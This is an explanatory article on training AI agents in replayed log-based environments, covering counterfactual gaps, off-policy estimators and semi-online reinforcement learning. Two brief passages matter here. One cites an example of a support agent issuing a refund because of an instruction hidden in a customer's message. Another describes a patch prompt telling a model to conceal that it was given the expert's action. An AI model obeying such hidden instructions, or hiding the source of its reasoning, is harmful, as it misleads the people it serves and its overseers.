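# Counterfactual gaps when agents are trained on replayed logs

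## What is a replayed environment, and what does its log leave out?

A replayed environment is a training environment for an AI agent in which the responses come from a log, or from something derived from a log, instead of from the real system. An agent here is a language model that acts through software, for example by clicking through web pages, querying a company's database, running commands in a terminal or writing to a customer. The log records what an agent or person saw in earlier runs, what they did and what response they got. Developers use replayed environments because practice on real websites and real customers is slow, expensive and sometimes harmful. But a log contains responses only to the actions that somebody took. When an agent in training tries a different action, the replay has to return a response that nobody recorded.

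### Observation, action, response, reward

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a screenshot or a customer's message, and chooses an action. The environment returns a response, which feeds into the next observation. The sequence of observations and actions in one run of this loop is called a trajectory. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In current systems, the policy is usually a language model that reads the task and the trajectory so far and writes the next action.

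Suppose a customer writes to an online shop's customer-service agent that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, and the shop's database returns the price and delivery date. The agent then checks the policy and gets the rule on damaged goods. It issues the refund, the payment system confirms it, and the agent closes the ticket. The log records these four actions and the response that followed each one.

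Reinforcement learning trains a policy using a reward, a number that measures how well a run went. In the standard procedure that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the agent repeatedly acts and observes the resulting state and reward, and the algorithm uses these observations to update the policy. For language-model agents, the reward can be very sparse. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 at the last step if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise.

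Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, turns such rewards into a training signal by comparing several runs of the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight refund runs succeed, the average is 0.25, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely, without anyone having to mark which step was right. The runs must start from the same point and have different outcomes, because eight identical outcomes would leave nothing to compare.

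Imitating a log is simpler. The developer trains the model to produce the logged action in each logged situation, a method known as behavioural cloning. It needs no reward and no environment. However, it only trains the agent to match the behaviour in the log, and an agent that makes one mistake can land in a situation the log does not contain, where it has no example to follow and may keep making mistakes until the run ends. Levine and colleagues give a worst-case upper bound on the expected number of mistakes. With an error rate of ε per step and a run of H steps, the bound grows with H²ε, even if every logged action was the best one available. It grows only with Hε if the learner can act for itself and then receive the correct action for each situation it reached. For a run of twenty steps, H²ε is 400ε and Hε is 20ε.

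Offline reinforcement learning lies between the two. The algorithm gets a fixed set of logged data and no further contact with the environment, and it is meant to produce a better policy than the one that generated the data. Training in a replayed environment is similar, except that the agent acts during training and receives responses. The log is still the main or only evidence of how the real system behaves.

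### Why developers train on logs

Speed is one reason not to train an agent in the live environment, the real system that computes a fresh response to whatever the agent does. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple (2026) cut the time per browser action from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds by serving synthetic websites from their own machines and skipping animations, which made training as a whole 30 to 40% faster. Delays add up because training can involve thousands of actions. The travel-planning agent in *DeepTravel* (2025) made 12,883 tool calls in a single training pass over 500 queries.

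Live systems are also unstable. Websites time out or block visitors that look like bots, and Kar and colleagues name both as causes of unreliable training. In *DeepTravel*, the reward did not clearly improve when the agent trained against real travel services, and the developers instead used a sandbox with about a million cached items.

GRPO and related methods need many runs from the same starting point. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), resetting even an isolated test system, such as by starting a fresh browser session or loading a codebase, takes seconds to minutes. Live services often can't be reset. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) adds that online services and users' own environments are hard to copy in batches, which limits how many runs can happen in parallel.

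The strongest reason is probably the risk of harm. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict, and on a real website such an action may submit a form, delete a file or send a message. According to *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026), a policy practising on a live user account could move the user's money or do irreversible damage elsewhere on the internet. In the shop, eight practice runs on one live ticket could pay the same customer eight times.

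Logs avoid all this, and many companies already have them. Levine and colleagues pointed out that a business hoping to replace human operators can record the conversations those operators are already having. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach at the company T-Tech, training a support agent for a referral programme on 4,270 historical conversations.

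### What one log leaves out

Suppose the shop's agent had first asked the customer for a photo of the lamp. The customer might have sent a clear picture of a cracked shade, sent a picture of some other lamp, replied angrily, or dropped the claim. The right next step depends on what the customer does, and in some of these cases a refund would be a mistake. The shop has good reason to want to know what would happen, because asking for photos could reduce false claims or merely annoy honest customers. The log doesn't show this because asking for a photo is an off-log action, meaning one for which the log holds no response at that point in the run.

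Off-log actions far outnumber logged ones. If the agent has ten possible actions at each of four steps, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible sequences, and one log holds one of them. Even if each action could bring only one response, a full account of the case would need 11,110 responses (10 after the first step, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000), and the log has four. An agent that writes free text has many more than ten possible actions, since it can phrase a request for a photo in many ways.

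More logs help less than this arithmetic suggests. A thousand tickets come from a thousand customers with different orders, so they do not show a thousand branches of one case. If the staff all follow the same routine, the logs mostly repeat the same branch. More logs help only if they improve coverage, which is how much of what a new policy might do is represented in the log. Coverage depends on the logging policy, the agent or person whose actions produced the log. If the shop's operators never ask for photos, their logs will not include a customer's reply to that request, however many logs there are.

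Logs from other kinds of software have the same limit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2World*, work from recordings of people using phone apps and observe that each recording shows a single path from one initial state. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) notes that a terminal agent's trajectory shows only the files and folders the agent touched, and sometimes only part of a file. So a log can omit much of what existed before anyone acted, as well as the results of actions that weren't taken.

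### Four kinds of replay

Replayed environments come in roughly four kinds. Fixed transcripts and stores of cached responses can return only what the log contains. Models that emulate responses and working environments rebuilt from records can also respond to some actions that are not in the log.

The most limited kind is a fixed transcript, which the agent can only follow. In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) train agents to operate phone screens using recorded expert runs. If the agent's action matches the expert's, the agent receives the next recorded screen. Otherwise there is no next screen, and the developers need another way to continue the run. In the refund case, the agent would have to look up the order, check the policy, issue the refund and close the ticket, in that sequence. If it asked for a photo, the transcript would contain no reply.

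A store of cached responses is more flexible because it looks up each response by the request that produced it, regardless of when that request came in the run. The shop's agent could check the policy before looking up the order and still get both answers. Kar and colleagues record all the traffic between a browser and a website and index the replies this way. They kept 15,600 such environments with their tasks. Requests carry timestamps and session tokens that change from visit to visit. Unless rules strip these out before matching, even a click recorded in the log can produce a cache miss, meaning that no stored response matches the request.

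A photo request would be a more serious cache miss, because the store has nothing to match it to. The benchmark *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents that call software tools, accepts extra calls and some changes of order. But a call with no recorded counterpart returns an error, so an agent that takes an entirely new route fails. Its designers accepted this to keep scores comparable, since on live systems an agent's result would depend on the day of the test. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) concludes that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent makes different requests, and that the developer must decide in advance how to treat unmatched calls.

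A model that emulates responses removes the cache miss. Chen and colleagues at Meta built DreamGym, in which a language model works out the next state and reward from the task, the run so far and the most similar stored experiences. They argue that an agent can learn from responses that are not perfectly realistic, provided the responses are varied and informative and follow sensibly from its actions. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that a model can write plausible tool responses from a description of the tools, the interaction history and one reference trajectory, without access to the real test system. Emulation can also work without logs. In *Salesforce Koa*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) start from written specifications of business agents, and a single helper model plays the customer, supplies tool outputs where no real system exists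 and judges the result. An emulator would answer the photo request at once, perhaps with a description of a cracked lampshade, but this customer might not have sent such a photo.

The remaining kind is a working environment rebuilt from records. The developer uses the log to work out how the system behaves, then writes, or has a model write, software that behaves the same way. Such an environment keeps its own state. In a rebuilt shop, a refund would change the order, and that change would affect a second attempt to refund it. Wang and colleagues built 50 app environments from 1,570 recordings. They leave a control visible but inert when the recordings do not establish what it does. A rebuilt environment may therefore respond to fewer actions than an emulator, but it computes the consequences of the actions it supports and carries them forward. A photo request would still need a customer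 to answer it, and code rebuilt from the shop's database does not include a customer.

These kinds overlap. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a hybrid in which a program first extracts general rules from the recordings, a model then uses those rules to propose each response, and a surrounding program controls which state changes take effect. The reasoning behind this design applies to emulators and rebuilt environments generally. A recorded step is evidence about one interaction, but a simulation needs knowledge that also holds in situations the recordings do not contain.

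### The counterfactual gap

The counterfactual gap is the difference between what a replay returns after an off-log action and what the real environment would have returned. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if something had been different. Levine and colleagues place such questions at the core of offline reinforcement learning, because a policy can only improve on the log by doing something different from it. These questions are older than language-model agents. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) examined how a new policy would have performed in place of the one that produced the data. That work dealt with single decisions, each with its own feedback. An agent makes a chain of decisions, so if the log lacks the customer's reply to the photo request, it also lacks everything that would have followed from that reply.

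For some actions, the gap is close to zero. The support agent that Stoianov and colleagues trained has seven tools, all of which only read information. For offline replay, the developers exported the customer's full records as they stood at the time of the conversation, so an agent that opens a record the human operator never looked at still gets the right contents. But if the agent asks the customer a clarifying question, it never gets an answer, because the offline benchmark stops each conversation at the customer's last message. A judge can assess only whether the question was sensible.

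How well a replay does overall is a matter of fidelity, or how closely it matches the real environment's observations and effects. Wang and colleagues insist on the effects: a copy that looks right and ends with the right final value can still respond wrongly along the way. Three things open or widen the gap, and a fourth is what it does to training:

- A snapshot, a saved copy of an environment's state or content at one moment, goes out of date, so the agent may learn a refund policy that the shop has since changed.
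- Real environments are partly random, which makes a logged response one of several that could have followed, and Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, note that a re-run of an agent rarely repeats the earlier trajectory.
- An emulated response, which a model generates in place of the real environment's response, may be invented, and *EnvFactory* (2026) names such hallucination as a reason why training on simulated tools carries over poorly to real applications.
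- If only the logged path leads to a reward, training pushes the agent to stay on that path, even when asking for the photo would have been the better choice.

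## Why can the log alone not say what an untaken action would have done?

Two environments can produce the same log and still respond differently to an action that nobody took. The log cannot show which environment produced it, so any estimate of what the untaken action would have done depends on an assumption from outside the log. If the logging policy sometimes took the action, the assumptions can be mild, but the number of logs needed for an estimate grows very quickly with the length of the run.

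### Two worlds with the same log

If asked for a photo, the customer with the broken lamp would send a picture of the cracked shade if honest, or of some other lamp if lying. The agent never asks, and in both cases the log contains the same four actions and four responses. A method that uses only the log must therefore predict the same photo in both cases, and it will be wrong in at least one of them.

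In *Exploration Scavenging*, Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) call evaluating a new policy "hopeless" when the logging policy never takes the action that the new policy prefers. They also prove that evaluation can be impossible even if the logging policy takes each action half of the time.

The proof uses single decisions with two situations and two actions. In the shop version, half the orders are cheap and half are expensive. The operators always refund cheap orders at once and always ask for a photo on expensive ones. A proposed policy does the reverse. The table gives the reward in two possible worlds, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one.

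| Order and action | In the log? | Reward in World A | Reward in World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, refund at once | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Expensive, ask for a photo | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Cheap, ask for a photo | No | 0 | 1 |
| Expensive, refund at once | No | 0 | 1 |

The logs from World A and World B look the same, however many there are, but the new policy earns 0 on every order in World A and 1 on every order in World B. Any method that estimates the new policy's value from the log must give the same estimate for both worlds, so it is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Whether the log is enough to evaluate the new policy therefore depends on how often each action appears in the situations where that policy would take it, not just on how often it appears overall.

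Developers can use knowledge from outside the log to estimate what an untaken action would have done, but the estimate is only as good as that knowledge. For example, a developer may know that most customers who report a broken lamp do have one. Langford and colleagues rely on a similar outside assumption when they evaluate ways of placing adverts. They assume that the chance of a click is the advert's own appeal on that page multiplied by a factor for its position. If that is right, clicks on an advert in third place can also be used to estimate how it would have done in first place.

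*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) assumes only that outcomes change smoothly between similar situations. This weak assumption gives a range for the new policy's value instead of a single number. The usual alternative is a model that extrapolates from logged actions to unlogged ones, which the paper describes as relying on a strong assumption that nobody can verify. Such models also tend to overvalue unlogged actions.

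### Importance weighting

If the logging policy sometimes took the actions that the new policy prefers, the log can support an estimate without any model of the environment. The standard method is importance weighting. It gives more weight to logged runs that the new policy would produce more often than the logging policy did, and less weight to runs that it would produce less often. The weight of a run with T steps is

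w = [new(a₁) / log(a₁)] × [new(a₂) / log(a₂)] × … × [new(a_T) / log(a_T)]

Here new(a₁) is the probability that the new policy takes the first logged action, given everything the agent had seen by then, and log(a₁) is the probability that the logging policy took it. The estimate of the new policy's average reward is the average, over all runs, of each run's reward times its weight.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the weight as the probability of the whole trajectory under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. Both probabilities include the chances that the environment responded as it did, which cancel because they are the same under either policy.

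Reweighting the logged outcomes works well for a single decision. Suppose operators ask for a photo in 20% of cases and refund at once in the other 80%, while an agent following the new policy would ask in 60% and refund at once in 40%. Logged photo requests get a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and logged refunds get 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If 90% of photo requests and 70% of immediate refunds end well, the weighted average is 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.82. This exactly matches the success rate the agent would achieve under the new policy, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7.

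The weights become extreme over many steps. Take a ten-step run in which the new policy chooses each logged action with probability 0.9 and the logging policy chose it with probability 0.1. Each step multiplies the weight by 9, and 9¹⁰ is about 3.5 billion. The new policy would produce this run about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but the logging policy produces it once in ten billion runs (0.1¹⁰). A developer with a million logs will almost certainly have no copy of it, so the estimate will leave out about a third of what the new policy does. If the logs do contain a copy, its weight will dominate the estimate.

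*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives this problem its name. The variances of the individual steps multiply, so the variance of the whole weight can grow exponentially with the length of the run. To avoid this, the paper weights states by how often each policy visits them, instead of weighting whole runs. That removes the long product, but the log must still contain the states that the new policy visits. This requirement is hard to meet for a language-model agent, because it acts on the full text of its run so far, and two runs rarely share that text for long.

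If the logging probability is zero, the weight is undefined because it divides by zero. In practice, the developer never computes this weight, since no run in the log contains that action. Importance weighting therefore requires coverage, which means the logging policy must give a nonzero probability to every action the new policy might take, in every situation where it might take it.

Agents that write free text constantly come close to violating this. Gonuguntla (2026) points out in *The Replay Gap* that the logging policy gives almost no probability to most of the commands that another model would write, and that the weights also have to remain usable over runs of 50 steps. To measure how quickly two models diverge, Gonuguntla interrupted coding agents 30% of the way through a run, rebuilt the environment and let a different model continue. The new model's first command differed from the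 logged one in about three quarters of cases. Only 3% of the remaining logged steps came before the first difference when a larger model took over, and 8% when a smaller one did. Some of this is noise, because runs also diverged when the original model continued, but the corresponding figures were then 27% and 74%.

Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's own logged run on the same task. The predictions were wrong in all five cases where they mattered, missing three successes and forecasting two that never happened. With only five cases, and small models that solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, this is weak evidence of how often such predictions would fail for stronger agents.

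Developers often don't know the logging probabilities, which is a more basic difficulty with the weights. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one set of agent logs may mix different models, prompts and versions. Human operators don't record how likely they were to do something else. Developers can estimate the probabilities from the log, but for free text that means estimating the chance of a sentence that appears only once.

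### The replay estimator

Another approach is to ignore every logged decision on which the two policies disagree. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used it in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* to test ways of choosing the main story on Yahoo's front page. For each visit in the log, their replay estimator checks which article the new policy would have shown. It keeps the visit only if that article matches the one in the log, and then counts whether the visitor clicked. Unlike a replayed environment, the replay estimator never has to produce a response to an action that isn't in the log.

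Skipping is only safe if the logging policy chose at random. Suppose the shop's operators ask for photos only when a claim looks suspicious, and the new policy would ask everyone. The matching cases would then all be suspicious claims, so the estimate would not reflect how the new policy does with ordinary customers. If the operators had tossed a coin to decide whether to ask, the matching cases would contain about the same mix of customers as the full log.

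Li and colleagues prove this for a logging policy that chooses among K options with equal probability. Each visit then has a 1/K chance of matching, whoever the visitor is, so the estimate has no systematic error. But T usable visits require K × T logged ones on average. Yahoo had about 20 articles available at any moment and about 40 million logged visits, so it still had enough data after losing 95% of the visits. The estimated click rates were very close to those of the same policy running live, both for individual articles and for each day. For logging policies that are random but favour some options, the method needs an extra step that discards still more data.

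The choice needn't be random as long as it is unrelated to the situation. Langford and colleagues show that even a fixed schedule works if it includes each action often enough. In the shop, operators could ask for photos on every second ticket.

A visit to Yahoo's front page involves one decision, but an agent's run involves many, and the estimator can keep a run only if the new policy's choice matches the logged action at every step. If the new policy picks the logged action 90% of the time at each step, the estimator keeps about 12% of twenty-step runs (0.9²⁰). At 50% per step, it keeps about one in a million.

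Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, extended the replay estimator to runs of several steps. One of their methods computes the importance weight of a whole run and keeps the run with a probability proportional to that weight, so the kept runs are distributed as if the new policy had produced them. They tested it on records of 11,550 players of an educational game, where the algorithm had 11 possible actions. With only four decisions per run and an algorithm whose choices were partly random, the data ran out after about 261 runs on average.

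Mandel and colleagues also explain why an evaluator that steps through the log should stop when it finds no matching data, instead of dropping that run and starting another. Suppose half of the shop's customers are angry and the new policy offers them a voucher, which operators almost never did. If the evaluator drops every run without a match, nearly all the remaining customers are calm, and the new policy looks better or worse than it is. Using a model to fill in the missing data can also mislead. In one of their tests, a model fitted to 100 logged steps soon made an algorithm appear to learn much faster than it did.

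### How many logs would be enough?

In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) examine whether a better logging policy could solve the problem. They consider environments with a finite number of states S and A possible actions in each state. The state includes everything that affects what happens next. The developer may choose any logging policy that depends only on the current state, but must fix it before collecting data, without any knowledge of the environment. For every environment of the given size, the learning algorithm must then return, with probability greater than 1 − δ, a policy whose expected total reward over H steps is within ε of the best possible.

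Their theorem holds for any positive whole numbers S and A, any horizon H > 0, any ε between 0 and 1/2 and any δ between 0 and 1. Such an algorithm needs at least

Ω(A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²)

logged runs, where Ω means "up to a constant factor". The bound holds even if each action always leads to the same next state. In the theorem's setting, average rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, and the observed rewards may be noisy.

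The proof uses an environment like a combination lock, where a reward depends on getting a whole sequence of actions right. With ten actions and four steps, a random logger finds the right sequence once in 10,000 runs, which is also the number of possible action sequences in the refund case. With twenty steps, it does so once in 10²⁰ runs. The number of states enters the formula because a lock with few states has a short combination. Learning from logs is feasible if either S or H is small, and Xiao and colleagues show that uniformly random logging then doesn't need much more data than the lower bound.

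They also show that no logging policy does better in the worst case than choosing uniformly at random. The exponential bound still applies even if the logging policy is already within 2ε of the best and the goal is to halve that shortfall. When the goal is average reward over an endless run, no finite number of logs is enough.

If the developer can try any action in any state, as in a simulator, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. Much the same is true if the developer can adjust the logging policy as the data come in.

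This is a worst-case result, and its assumptions are pessimistic for language-model agents. A refund conversation is not structured like a combination lock, and a model trained on millions of conversations can partly predict how customers react before it is trained on any logs. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that enough logs of ordinary length will reveal the best policy, but it does not show that training on a particular set of logs will fail. An agent can beat the bound only because of structure in the task or what it learned beforehand.

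### When the log hides part of the state

Real logs leave out some of what mattered when an action was taken, though we have assumed a complete record so far. Two runs can show the same screen while the systems behind it are in different states, and the same next action then leads to different results.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found such a case in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that agents operate by writing code. They took a recorded run with 65 interactions and rebuilt its final state in two ways. Both versions matched the record in their printed outputs, database changes and task test results. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program in each version. It logged out of the current session, then tried to read and change a playlist using a login token from earlier in the run. One version accepted the request and the other refused it.

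The cause was a detail that none of the three checks covered. The agent had logged in 20 times. In one version, every login produced a new token, so logging out cancelled only the latest. In the other, every login produced the same token, and logging out cancelled it. The system kept its list of cancelled tokens outside the database. This is a single case from a program the researchers wrote to expose the difference, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A more detailed comparison of the recorded requests could have distinguished the two versions.

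Information missing from the log is a bigger problem if it also influenced the logged actions. Suppose operators speak to customers on unrecorded phone calls, ask for a photo if the customer sounds evasive, and otherwise give an immediate refund. Whatever the operator does, 40% of evasive customers' cases and 90% of the others end well. The log will therefore show good outcomes for 40% of photo requests and 90% of immediate refunds. Someone who sees only the log would conclude that asking for photos makes outcomes much worse, although it has no effect.

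The log would look the same if customers were all alike and photo requests did drive them away. The two-worlds argument therefore applies even to an action that appears often in the log. Importance weighting doesn't help, because it assumes that nothing outside the record affected both the choice of action and the outcome. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calls this assumption sequential ignorability and derives the weighting formula from it.

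### On average, or in this very run?

"What would have happened if the agent had asked for a photo?" can be a question about how such requests turn out on average for customers like this one. It can also be about what this customer would have done that day if only the agent's action had been different and every chance event had stayed the same. An experiment can answer the question about averages by comparing a random half of customers who are asked for photos with the half who aren't. It can't settle what one particular customer would have done, because nobody can both ask and not ask the same customer at the same moment.

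Suppose an experiment finds that half of customers are satisfied after an immediate refund and half are satisfied after a photo request. The same people might be satisfied either way, or the people who like one treatment might be exactly those who dislike the other. The experiment would give the same result in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether a customer who was happy with an immediate refund would also have been happy with a photo request.

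Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible next states. The logged action leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. For the alternative action, the probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The environment could choose the next state by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, with each state assigned a stretch of that range as long as its probability. The logged run led to state 2, so if the stretches lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, a number in that range would lead to state 3. But if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would lead to state 4. Both orders produce the right probabilities for both actions, so no amount of data can show which is correct, even though they give different outcomes for this run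 under the alternative action.

Oberst and Sontag add a rule to choose between such arrangements. Here, the rule excludes a switch from state 2 to state 3, because the alternative action made state 3 less likely and did not change the probability of state 2. They acknowledge that data cannot test the rule. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) instead computes upper and lower bounds that hold whichever arrangement is true.

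Training depends mostly on an action's average effect, because reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward over many runs. A replayed environment therefore doesn't have to reproduce what one particular customer would have sent. Its responses to photo requests only need to come up as often as they would from real customers in the same situation. Averaging what would have happened in each run also gives the average effect, but according to *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), this is only certain to work if the model of the environment is perfect. With an imperfect model, the result can be quite different from estimating the average directly.

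The single-run question comes up when a developer wants to know which step ruined a particular run. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses the example of a support agent that issues a refund because of an instruction hidden in a customer's message. Shah's method repeats a step many times and lets the agent continue each time, which gives a range of outcomes. Each repeat also reruns all the later steps, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Using the same random numbers in every branch would help isolate the step, but Shah leaves that for later work. *ReplayRCA* (2026) addresses part of the problem by adding a placebo, a second attempt without the correction, so that a lucky retry doesn't count as evidence that the correction worked.

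Software can sometimes repeat chance events exactly by restoring the state of its random-number generator, but this isn't possible with a customer. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved a test environment at 24 points and continued from the copies with the same actions and the same random seed. When the environment's tools failed at random 5% of the time, the continuation differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points. With a 20% failure rate, it differed at 20 points. The copies did not include how far the random-number generator had advanced. Once the researchers restored that as well, all 24 continuations matched at both rates.

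## What can a training system do when the agent leaves the logged path?

When an agent takes an action that isn't in the log, the training system can end the run, or replace the action with the logged one and continue. It can also return a stored response to a similar request, or get a new response from a live system. Some training methods avoid the problem because they never need a response to the agent's action. Each option depends on an assumption about what the missing response would have been, or about how much it matters.

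### Match or stop

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning for phone agents trains on each recorded step separately. The agent sees the recorded screen and the expert's earlier actions, proposes an action, and earns a reward if it matches the expert's. The next step starts from the expert's next screen, whatever the agent proposed. The log therefore always has a screen to show, but the agent never has to work from a history it produced itself during training, as it must when someone uses it.

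Lu and colleagues blame this difference for the poor results of such agents on tasks with many steps. Their method, which they call semi-online reinforcement learning, lets the agent keep its own history, including the reasoning it writes before each action. The recording only supplies the screens. The transition rule is

next screen = the recorded next screen, if the agent's action matches the expert's
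next screen = none, otherwise

The rule assumes that the same action on the same screen always leads to the same next screen. This is reasonable for many phone apps but not for customers, who can respond differently to the same action. The run ends when the agent takes an action that isn't in the log, so the rule doesn't require predicting the result.

Since this rule keeps only actions that match the expert's, the agent's history differs from the expert's mainly in its reasoning. This difference matters when the agent has to remember something. In one test task, the agent had to look at a picture of a receipt in one app and type the transactions into a file in another. The agent trained by the full method noted the date, item and price in its reasoning and carried them through 12 steps. The one trained by ordinary offline reinforcement learning planned to move to the next app but ended the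 task instead.

Stopping a run at the first mismatch leaves much of the recording unused, so the agent gets little practice on later steps, especially early in training. An agent that matches the expert at 70% of steps reaches the eighth step in 8% of its runs (0.7⁷). In Lu and colleagues' tests, the untrained base model completed an average of 16.8% of a recorded run before its first mismatch.

### Patching the run

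To reach those later steps, Lu and colleagues added a patch module. When the agent's action doesn't match the expert's, the module substitutes the expert's action, returns the recorded next screen and lets the agent continue. Each run can receive a limited number of patches, after which another mismatch ends it. The final system allows one patch per run.

The agent normally writes some reasoning before it acts and rereads it later, so the patch module also has to decide what reasoning to attach to the inserted action. Lu and colleagues tried three ways:

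- The module leaves the reasoning blank.
- A separate model, such as DeepSeek-R1, writes reasoning that leads to the expert's action.
- The agent's own model writes it, with the expert's action as a hint. The prompt tells the model to conceal that it received one.

With 1,000 training samples, an agent trained on runs that stopped at the first mismatch completed 30.0% of tasks on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in working Android apps. Allowing one blank patch per run raised this to 34.0%, and allowing unlimited blank patches raised it to 34.5%. Patches with reasoning from the agent's own model gave 31.4% with one patch per run and 32.8% with no limit. Patches with reasoning from a separate model did worse than stopping, at 24.6% with one patch and 24.0% with no limit. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two models' styles of reasoning.

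A patched history contains consequences of actions the agent did not choose. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the order, checks the policy and asks for a photo, but the log has a refund at that last step. The patch replaces the photo request with the refund and returns the payment system's confirmation. The history then reads as if the agent had issued the refund. The agent practices closing a ticket after a refund, but not dealing with whatever the customer would have sent in response to the photo request.

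Lu and colleagues criticise training on fixed histories because agents never learn to recover from their errors. Patches still don't let the agent practise recovery, because they remove the wrong action from the history and its effects never appear on the screen. To provide this practice, *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) adds verified continuations from situations that an agent reaches only by straying.

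### What the agent earns at each step

The reward for a step depends on how closely the agent's action matches the expert's:

r = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × type + 0.5 × exact match

Each term is 0 or 1, and a term counts only if all earlier terms are 1. An action in the right format but of the wrong type earns 0.1. An action of the right type but with the wrong details, such as a tap on the wrong button, earns 0.5. A full match earns 1.

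Lu and colleagues also credit each step with part of the rewards that follow it, multiplying the next step's reward by 0.5, the one after by 0.25, and so on. The sum includes the first mismatch and stops there, so an action gets no credit for what happens after a patch. In the refund example, the first two actions match and earn 1 each, while the photo request earns 0.1. The order lookup is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 1.525, even if the agent closes the ticket correctly after the patch. The algorithm then compares these totals across several runs of the same task, as GRPO does, and adds a second comparison between whole runs.

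The photo request earns 0.1 whether or not it was a good idea. In a worked example from *GUI-Libra* (2026), an agent matches the demonstrations more often while its real success rate falls, because several actions are valid and the demonstration contains only one.

### How well semi-online training worked

Lu and colleagues compared several ways of training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. The static test in the table gives the agent the correct history at every step and checks only its next action. AndroidWorld runs the apps and checks whether the agent completed the task.

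| Training | Correct steps on the static test | Tasks completed on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 14.9% |
| Imitation of expert runs | 56.1% | 21.7% |
| Ordinary offline reinforcement learning | 59.0% | 15.7% |
| Semi-online only | 66.8% | 30.4% |
| Imitation, then semi-online (UI-S1) | 68.2% | 34.0% |

Ordinary offline reinforcement learning improved the static score by 6.3 points, but on AndroidWorld the gain was worth about one task in 116. On another benchmark of live web tasks, it lowered success from 28.8% to 19.8%. Semi-online training roughly doubled the base model's score on AndroidWorld without any contact with a live app. (The paper's abstract reports a gain of only 12 points because it starts from the 22.0% published for the base model. The base model scored 14.9% with Lu and colleagues' own prompt.)

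Keeping the agent's own history accounts for only part of the jump from 15.7% to 30.4%. Semi-online training also credits actions with later rewards, which the ordinary version doesn't. In a smaller experiment without patches, adding this credit raised the average share of a recorded run that the agent completed from 22.2% to 27.9%. Patches also explain only part of the improvement, since the version that stopped at the first mismatch reached 30.0% after imitation training.

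The same replay rule can also be used to test agents. Lu and colleagues' metric, Semi-Online Performance (SOP), lets the agent work from its own history through a recorded run and stops at the first mismatch. It averages the share of steps completed and the share of runs completed in full. Across the models they compared, SOP explained 93.4% of the variance in AndroidWorld scores, while the static test explained 47.0%. For example, an agent called AgentCPM-GUI got 69.2% of steps right on the static test, slightly more than UI-S1, but it completed only 16.4% of AndroidWorld tasks, and SOP correctly ranked it below UI-S1.

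This makes SOP a useful, low-effort check when a developer has to choose between agents. It does not estimate an agent's live success rate, because an agent still fails if it takes a different valid route. The correlation also comes from agents that mostly learned from similar phone recordings. An agent that had learned better routes than the experts' could score badly on SOP but do well on a real phone.

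### Cutting the run at the first invalid step

*SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser form of match or stop and no patches. At every screen in a recording, the model proposes eight actions. The system links the first proposal from each screen into one candidate run, the second proposal from each into another, and so on. It then cuts each candidate at its first invalid step.

An action is valid if it is close enough to the expert's. A tap must land within a set distance of the recorded one, and typed text must share enough words with the recorded text. A scroll must start near the same place and go in the same direction. For buttons such as "back" and "home", the action only has to be of the same type. This leniency assumes that nearby actions have the same effect. Two taps on one large button usually do, but two taps the same distance apart can also land on different buttons.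 An action that follows another good route still counts as invalid if it isn't close to the expert's, because the check doesn't test whether the app would have accepted the action or whether it would have helped.

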